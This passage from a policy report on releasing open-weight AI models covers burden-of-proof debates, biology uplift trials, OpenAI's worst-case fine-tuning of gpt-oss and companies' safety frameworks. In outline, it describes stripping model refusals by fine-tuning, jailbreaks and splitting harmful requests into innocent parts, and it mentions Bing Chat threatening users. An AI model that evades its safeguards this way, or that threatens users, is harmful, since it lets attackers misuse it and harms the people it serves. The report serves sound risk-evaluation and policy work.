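US law may also favour this side, because if courts treat weights as speech, the government will normally have to justify restricting them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle described the question as unsettled but argued that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections regardless.

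The first argument for the opposing view is that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and demands thorough testing and independent evaluation before release for models suspected of this ability. The second argument is that the developer can test the model before release, while outsiders may have no access at all. If the government must prove danger, a developer that runs few tests may face fewer restrictions than one that looks hard for problems.

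Tse and colleagues turn this approach into a release rule, under which a developer should publish the weights without special restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and versions that users might maliciously modify. They would also set the danger threshold at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model loses the controls that might contain the risk. Özcan and colleagues ask for concrete, testable safety criteria, so that developers would at least know what they have to show.

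To compare the rules using invented numbers, suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 100 in its first year, but there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous and causes harm of 10,000. The expected harm is 200, twice the benefit. A rule that requires proof of danger would still allow the release, because the model is probably harmless, and the expected net loss would be 100. Forbidding the release would avoid the harm but give up the benefits.

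Now suppose the developer can test the model for three months, which forfeits a quarter of the first year's benefits. If the tests catch every dangerous model and never raise a false alarm, the expected result is a gain of about 74 (0.98 × 75). If they catch only half of the dangerous models, the expected result is a loss of about 26 (0.99 × 75 − 0.01 × 10,000). A duty to test can therefore beat both simpler rules, but only if the tests are good, because with poor tests developers would meet the requirement and still publish dangerous models.

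### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Critics also question whether the existing evidence is neutral enough to rely on so heavily. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that several biases shape it. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023. Harms to society are also harder to measure than a model's performance, and a record without accidents can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

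Companies that face regulation also fund and conduct much of the research. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. They also object that five of the 17 signatories of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had undisclosed ties to companies. These ties matter when weighing the article, but they do not refute its argument. The history of tobacco also does not show that a demand for evidence about AI is insincere.

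Casper and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which limits how they do it, for instance by requiring them to document their tests. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that the less a government knows, the more it needs process rules that produce information.

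They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by the developer and by independent outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they counted nine of the 15 as fully adopted by the European Union and only one, a government institute for AI, by the United States. They respond to the objection that such duties would burden companies by saying that major developers have already voluntarily promised the most costly ones. They also address the fear that disclosure would lead to stricter laws, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

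This brings the two sides closer than their rhetoric suggests. NTIA was also willing to compel audits where appropriate, and Casper and colleagues do not claim that ignorance by itself justifies a ban. The harder disagreement is over whether developers must wait for satisfactory test results before releasing a model. A duty to publish results is a process rule, but a duty to wait is a substantive one because it limits what a developer may do. The argument for postponing substantive rules therefore applies to the duty to wait, as does the counterargument that release is irreversible.

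*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations and proposals related to AI. After adjusting for length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues say these figures conflict with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a possible delaying tactic.

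The study suggests that a request for comments is a poor way to learn what developers know about their own models. The figures do not prove bad faith, since a citation count does not measure quality, and trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited more than the companies did.

### What became of the advice, and who tests now

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" behind marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "one approach" and says it is an open question whether some open-weight models need special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or special exemptions. The change in wording may mean little, but agreement on using marginal risk has not settled who must supply the evidence.

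President Trump removed the legal basis for NTIA's work in January 2025 by revoking Biden's order. By August 2026 the White House had its own voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, but its position on open weights was hard to establish. On 5 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that open models would be exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote the same day that the exemption reportedly covered models made by US companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Eight days later, PYMNTS (2026), in *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File*, wrote that officials were reportedly preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all.

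The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and said it was unknown which models it covers. Government testing is part of US policy again, but without the openness that NTIA wanted. Outsiders cannot check what thresholds officials use or whether officials compare a model with anything else.

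Much of the public evidence now comes from developers and private organisations. Epoch AI estimates that the lag NTIA wanted the government to track has averaged four months since January 2026. OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before release and asked outsiders to review the method. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI chose which to adopt, and adopted nine. METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones.

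Even this much testing is unusual. In a review published through RAND in May 2026, Paskov and colleagues found that only one of 37 model families met all four of their proposed approaches. They observe that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models. The result measures how developers test, not how dangerous their models are, and some of the other 36 families may pose little risk. But it weakens any argument that treats a lack of evidence as reassuring, because the absence of alarming results is weak evidence about what models can do if developers have not run the relevant tests.

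Governments could require more tests, but they would have to decide how much to demand. EU law already requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate systemic risks. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) points out that calls for evidence-based policy leave open how much evaluation effort a regulator can legally justify. Without a method for deciding, the required tests could be too weak to protect people or too burdensome for what they reveal. The burden would be very different for a small developer and a company with a model near the frontier, and both may want to publish their weights.

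## Experiments on whether models help novices do dangerous biology

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), the biology study that Kapoor and colleagues used as a cautionary tale, was an early attempt to find out what an open-weight model adds to a person's abilities. The study recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from people with no expertise to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours to work out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, the largest open-weight language model of the time. One was Meta's own version, with its safeguards. Outsiders had fine-tuned the other, for about $200, to answer everything.

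Meta's version almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. No participant gathered all the information they needed, though one came very close.

The design measures the effect of removing safeguards. Gopal and colleagues wanted Meta's version to represent a future model with near-perfect refusals, and the comparison is fair for that purpose. But no group worked with the internet alone, so the study can't measure what the altered model adds to a search engine. Participants could also look up papers online, so their progress came from the model and the web together.

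The missing control group mattered because the information was already public. Gopal and colleagues had drawn up their scoring checklist from websites and scientific publications. They expected this objection and said they did not claim that models offer information people cannot get elsewhere. They argued instead that a model saves a novice from searching through many pages, and that people behave differently when a plan looks easy. That is plausible, but a control group could have tested at least the claim about saving effort. The model would have added little if people with only a search engine had completed as much of the checklist in three hours, whereas the case against publishing such models would have been much stronger if they had completed almost none of it.

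### Two controlled studies of planning

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model. Random assignment makes the groups roughly equal in skill and motivation, so the researchers can attribute a large enough difference in their results to the model.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports such a test, run at the research organisation RAND with language models from the summer of 2023. Each team of three played a malicious group in one of four scenarios and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. Eight specialists in biology and security rated the 12 plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

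Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for plans written without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 64% of the time if the models made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The members of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. Scores for the internet-only teams ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. An extra team of people skilled at jailbreaking had the highest score, 5.24, but fewer specialists rated its plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. Judging by its chat logs, this team seems to have done well because its members read the scientific literature carefully, not because of the model. With only four internet-only teams to compare against, one unusually good or bad team could hide a modest effect.

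The result also has limited bearing on open-weight models, because the models in the test kept their safeguards. One of them refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. An attacker who had removed the safeguards from an open-weight model would not have faced these refusals.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Only the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours.

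In OpenAI's experiment, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point accuracy scale than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers who test many outcomes are likely to find one that looks impressive by chance, so they require stronger evidence for each. With ten outcomes, a common rule lowers the p-value threshold from 5% to 0.5%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

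OpenAI summarised the result as at most a mild uplift, but acknowledged that a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects. It added that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. Nobody had established how large an increase in accuracy would be dangerous.

Both studies concern models that are now several generations old. RAND has since published a different view of newer models in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which is an expert assessment and not another trial.

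### From the computer to the laboratory

By early 2025 the best models outscored most specialists on written virology tests, but it was unclear whether beginners could make use of this ability. Two trials published in February 2026 had very different results, even though their participants used many of the same models.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

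The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices apparently did not get the models' best answers. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This affects the choice of baseline, because an open-weight model adds less if closed models already give the same answers. But these participants were working on test questions, and models may refuse more often when a person reveals a malicious purpose.

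Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, were off. This group also had access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks.

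The participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. These tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but leave out much of what a real attempt would involve, such as setting up a laboratory, obtaining the materials and combining the steps into one project.

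The main outcome was success at growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) succeeded at all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Other results were more favourable to the models. About 69% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they took about six days less. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models raised success at a typical task 1.42-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend.

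These figures are consistent with the fourfold gain at the computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer-based analyses and laboratory work. A novice who gets a correct answer still has to recognise it as correct and carry it out by hand. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

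### What a null result can rule out

If 50 people attempt a task with a model's help and none succeeds, their true chance of success could be zero, but it could also be several per cent. If each had a 5.8% chance, there would still be about a 5% probability that all 50 failed (0.942^50). The trial therefore rules out only success rates above about 5.8% at 95% confidence. When nobody succeeds, dividing three by the number of participants gives a good approximation of this limit (3/50, or 6%, in this case).

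| People who try and all fail | Highest success rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 17 people in the study by Gopal and colleagues fit the first row. None of them collected all the information they needed, but similar people could still have had a 16% chance of doing so in the same few hours. A success rate of 6%, or about one in 17, would also be alarming if the task were making a weapon.

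Comparing two groups is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

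The trial found no significant difference, but there could still be a real one, because the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 includes effects from cutting novices' success by three quarters to more than doubling it. The trial did rule out a fivefold improvement, which is well outside the interval. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, far below the 40% the researchers had planned for. These limits apply to novices with eight weeks and the models of mid-2025.

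*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a new analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including recommending the wrong materials and method for assembling DNA. A 2026 model recommended the right ones. So the novices' lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle, and because models have since improved, part of the null result may already be out of date. Only a new laboratory trial would show whether better advice is enough for novices to succeed.

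### Trials before an open release

Researchers have difficulty keeping up with new models. Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial finds that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its provider can still strengthen the safeguards.

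Righetti limits this proposal to decisions that are at least partly reversible, which excludes publishing weights. The developer of an open-weight model needs the evidence before release, when there is the least time to gather it. Trials of closed models can provide some of it. The laboratory trial used only closed models, but it ran them without classifiers, much as a user could run an open-weight model of similar ability. Developers can also test a modified model without human subjects, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

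Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, has run a small human trial to inform its estimate of marginal risk. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares Beam with Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Twenty people, ten with each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. They did not know which model they had and could use no other source. They did no laboratory work, and nobody tested their plans.

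The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero, so the entire gap comes from three people. This is no evidence that Beam helps novices more than Kimi does, but a trial this small could easily miss a real difference.

Reflection also used a post-AI baseline and had no internet-only group, so the trial does not show how much either model helps beyond a search engine. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

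### Novices and experts

Most of these trials tested novices, because people fear that AI will give dangerous skills to many who lack them. People with training may be a greater concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, because they are already capable, but that modest improvements could matter more when a group also has specialists, equipment and its own data.

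To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.04% and a skilled team's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance quadruples, while the team's rises by a quarter. But if 1,000 novices and ten skilled teams try, the model adds 0.3 expected successes among the novices and 0.5 among the teams. A trial of novices, however large, would miss the teams' larger increase in expected successes.

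OpenAI's trial seems to support this concern, since the biologists gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students. But only the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, so the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of removing safeguards. Righetti expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure, and dangerous research needs closer oversight.

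### Small chances of very great harm

Even a large trial can't measure tail risk directly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 people a year seriously try to cause a pandemic, and that a new model gives each of them a 0.1% chance of success where they had none before. The model would cause one pandemic every 50 years on average. If a pandemic killed a million people, the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths a year, which could outweigh many benefits. But if 77 people with the same chance of success used the model in a trial, there is a 93% chance that none would succeed. If the model instead raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, a standard trial would need about 47,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

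Estimates of such risks therefore depend on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert expected the yearly risk of a major epidemic to rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. That increase means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants thought AI would not meet that condition until after 2030, but that OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk had reached 1.5%. Yet o3 was among the models in the laboratory trial, where novices who had it did not complete the core tasks more often than those without it.

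Forecasters had underestimated how quickly models would master written tests, but they overestimated how much models would help beginners in that laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues had also asked the 77 people in their survey to predict the trial's outcome. The median prediction was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. Virologists were the furthest off, expecting 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The errors on both the tests and the trial are a reason to treat these groups' estimates of catastrophic risk as rough guides.

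Experts in the 2025 survey expected closed, jailbreak-resistant models and DNA screening together to bring the risk almost back to its original level, both in a scenario where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus and in one where it had enabled 50%. This supports keeping the weights of a model that can do this private. But DNA screening would also hinder someone using an open-weight model, so releasing the weights would not undo all of the reduction in risk.

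Critics reply that small, unmeasured chances of catastrophe can justify any restriction. In the invented example, nobody could tell from a trial whether the chance of success was 0.1% or a thousandth of that, yet the expected toll would be 20,000 deaths a year in the first case and 20 in the second. Someone could make the same argument against search engines, textbooks or university biology courses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the existing studies immature and often speculative, and argued that a confident claim of added risk needs both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. Restrictions may also carry a small chance of catastrophe, since a model that researchers can freely modify might help them stop a natural pandemic.

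The objection succeeds against anyone who simply names a catastrophe and a small probability, but it is weaker when the estimate can change in response to evidence. Trials can measure some of the conditions for a disaster, such as whether novices can complete the main laboratory steps, though not the disaster itself. In the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, the median risk fell after the 2025 trial, but forecasters said they would raise it to 1.3% if a future trial found that half of the novices succeeded. Developers and governments could likewise decide before a trial which results would lead them to restrict a model or relax restrictions. This would prevent either side from explaining away every result, though it would not settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

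Gopal and colleagues proposed a way to address tail risk without banning releases. Developers who publish weights would be liable for catastrophic damage above a set threshold and would have to carry insurance against it. Insurers would charge more for models with dangerous biological abilities, and thorough testing could lower premiums by reducing insurers' uncertainty. Developers would then pay for part of a risk that otherwise falls on the public. But insurers would have to base premiums on the same small trials and uncertain forecasts.

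## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

Human trials take too long to run before every release, so a developer releasing weights needs a faster way to estimate what people could do with them. OpenAI tried one in 2025 on gpt-oss-120b. It planned to publish this model and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*, the company postponed the release indefinitely in July over security concerns. It published both models on 5 August. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could.

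### Why the shipped model is the wrong one to test

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a new model refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker won't leave those refusals in place. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. After OpenAI fine-tuned it, the model scored above the estimated level of human experts.

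In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues looked for the same difference between models with and without safeguards in two older open-weight families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They tested models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap in dangerous abilities widened with size. Tests of the released version are therefore likely to be most misleading for the largest models.

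People also remove refusals in practice. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release.

### Building the worst case

OpenAI began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model did as well as before on general tests. OpenAI then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. The biology version practised with a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory procedures with mistakes that OpenAI had inserted for it to find. The cybersecurity version trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which players break into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept both versions private and described the training only in outline.

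OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. It did not run this test for AI self-improvement, the third area of severe risk it tracks, because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level in that area.

### The threshold and the rivals

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI commits to sufficiently reducing the risks of any model that reaches a level called High before deploying it. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond the help they would otherwise have. This level is also defined by counterfactual uplift, but it depends on what a novice could do with the model rather than on how the model compares with its latest rivals.

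OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions that OpenAI asked before the release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High in biology or cybersecurity. To help answer it, OpenAI compared the model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. For this, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which anyone could already download.

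The table gives the results of OpenAI's four main biology tests for the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

| Test | Expert level | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% (consensus answer of experts) | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
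| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. In the model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss, o3 comes first on that test as well.

SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. SecureBio's wider assessment, which included hands-on attempts to get dangerous help from the model, found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

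In cybersecurity, fine-tuning hardly helped. The fine-tuned version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI also had models plan and carry out whole attacks in five simulated networks, and no model completed one unaided. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove, and that it mostly failed through general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. They estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

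### What each comparison can support

The comparison with o3 supports the claim that gpt-oss was below High only if o3 was also below High, and o3 was close to that threshold. METR, an outside reviewer, notes that o3 had beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests, missing it only on the test of published procedures. OpenAI had also treated a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology weeks before it released gpt-oss. The best evidence that gpt-oss was below High is its weakness at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. One reviewer recommended dropping the test of published procedures from the threshold because it represents real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same safety signal.

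The comparison with o3 may understate how much gpt-oss added to what closed models already offered. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and was not available to the public. Wallace and colleagues treat this version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. If o3's safeguards blocked some of those attempts, gpt-oss added more than the scores suggest. A reviewer proposed counting closed models' refusals as failures. OpenAI declined because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would not have shown much about real malicious requests.

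The comparison with open-weight models is closer to the definition of marginal risk. It is also cautious in one respect, because it probably overstates the lead of gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the others, which the same training would probably have improved too. But test scores don't measure how easily people can run or modify a model, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. If a model only matches the others' scores but needs less hardware, it still gives more people access to the same ability.

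The answer also depended on the date, because new models from two other companies raised the baseline without making gpt-oss any safer. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out during the testing. OpenAI added them, found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

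Both biology comparisons rely on written tests, and the mid-2025 laboratory trial gives reason to doubt that a model with high scores on such tests will help novices in practice.

### How far the result depends on OpenAI's skill

The reliability of a worst-case test depends on how well the tester imitates an attacker. OpenAI used its most effective training methods and private data that a novice could not have assembled, so few attackers in 2025 could have done much better with the same approach. A less skilled developer could follow the same procedure, improve its model only slightly and report a worst case that understates the risk. Results from this method should therefore come with some evidence that the fine-tuning was competent.

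Even OpenAI's worst-case estimate of what attackers could achieve with gpt-oss may be too low. Wallace and colleagues say that their training sets were fairly small and their software tools basic, and that attackers might gain more by giving the model the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They have some evidence that those documents would not easily produce a large gain. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This suggests that attackers might gain little by restoring the material, but also that the reduction did little to make gpt-oss safer.

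OpenAI also excluded better-funded actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and publishes the result for others to build on. The weights will also remain available, so people who fine-tune gpt-oss years later may have better techniques than OpenAI had when it ran the test in 2025.

### What outsiders said

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test whose answers were not online. These changes made a falsely low result less likely.

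The reviewers' role was narrow, however. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. When METR asked for clear criteria for High, OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far either gpt-oss or o3 was from High, although they can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3.

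Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was less sure that the model fell below the High threshold. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, a post about the release, he gave perhaps a 25% chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High for biological and similar weapons, and a 35% chance for o3. He accepted that the tests were strong evidence that gpt-oss had little advantage over other open-weight models. But he thought the overall level of risk was more relevant to avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each developer justifies its own risks by pointing to the others.

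Greenblatt guessed that the release might cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but he tentatively supported it because he thought it would save more lives in the long run, partly by helping safety research. His estimates are rough, but his position shows that someone can doubt OpenAI's safety finding and still favour release, because neither of OpenAI's two questions covers benefits. One commenter replied that gpt-oss did much worse on unusual or private tests than on popular benchmarks and posed almost no risk. Greenblatt called this plausible.

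### Which comparison decided the matter

Because gpt-oss passed both comparisons, we can't tell from the decision what OpenAI would have done if it had passed only one. If the fine-tuned model had reached High, the framework would ordinarily have barred release until OpenAI had sufficiently reduced the risk, and safeguards that anyone can remove probably wouldn't have done that. If the model had stayed below High but far surpassed every other open-weight model, it is less clear what OpenAI would have done. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI gave more weight to added harm than in earlier releases because it could not intervene effectively after release, but they do not say how large an advance would have led OpenAI to withhold the model.

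In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 and not with other open-weight models, so the threshold was the only condition that applied. In biology, the threshold was the firmer of the two conditions. The comparison with other open-weight models provided extra reassurance about a model that some people thought might be near the threshold.

Like the fixed thresholds in NTIA's grid, the High threshold can also limit cumulative risk. Suppose it begins at 100 on some scale and the best open-weight model scores 80. Four releases in a row could each add only five points, and the fourth would reach 100. A developer that compared each one only with the latest rival would approve all four. Wallace and colleagues warn of this gradual rise and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

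### A moving target

Özcan and colleagues say OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but is "based on a moving target, tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight". The arrival of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking during the tests supports the "moving target" criticism, at least for the comparison with rival models. OpenAI's threshold does not move in the same way, but the company wrote it, applied it and kept the detailed criteria private. Outside reviewers were involved, but they did not provide oversight because none of them could block the release.

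OpenAI had good reason to ask what the release would change, because it could not withdraw the model afterward. It also argues that test scores alone cannot determine whether a model is High, because the answer also depends on likely attackers and available safeguards. That is a fair argument against a purely mechanical rule, but it does not explain why OpenAI could not publish the thresholds it said it had set in advance.

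OpenAI's test also did not oblige other developers to run their own. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run tests privately, but outsiders had no way to know. Any developer that then used the latest open-weight models as its baseline would have been comparing its own model with ones whose worst-case risks nobody had publicly measured.

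By late 2026 gpt-oss was no longer among the leading open-weight models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models in October, although its developer had not yet published the weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led among models that people could already download. By that comparison, a new release as capable as gpt-oss would now add very little to what is already available.

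In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's closed Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. In 2025, scoring below o3 indicated that a model was below High, because o3 itself was below High. A new open-weight model could score well below Astra and still be High.

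## Company policies that measure risk against competitors' models

OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a fixed threshold as well as against competitors' models. Several companies also take competitors' models into account in their safety frameworks, the policies in which a developer sets out which abilities it would consider dangerous and how it would respond if a model crossed the threshold for one. These companies may lower their own safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the 13 compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models, explicitly or by implication.

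### What the clauses allow

The table shows the wording that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025.

| Company and version | What the company compares | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
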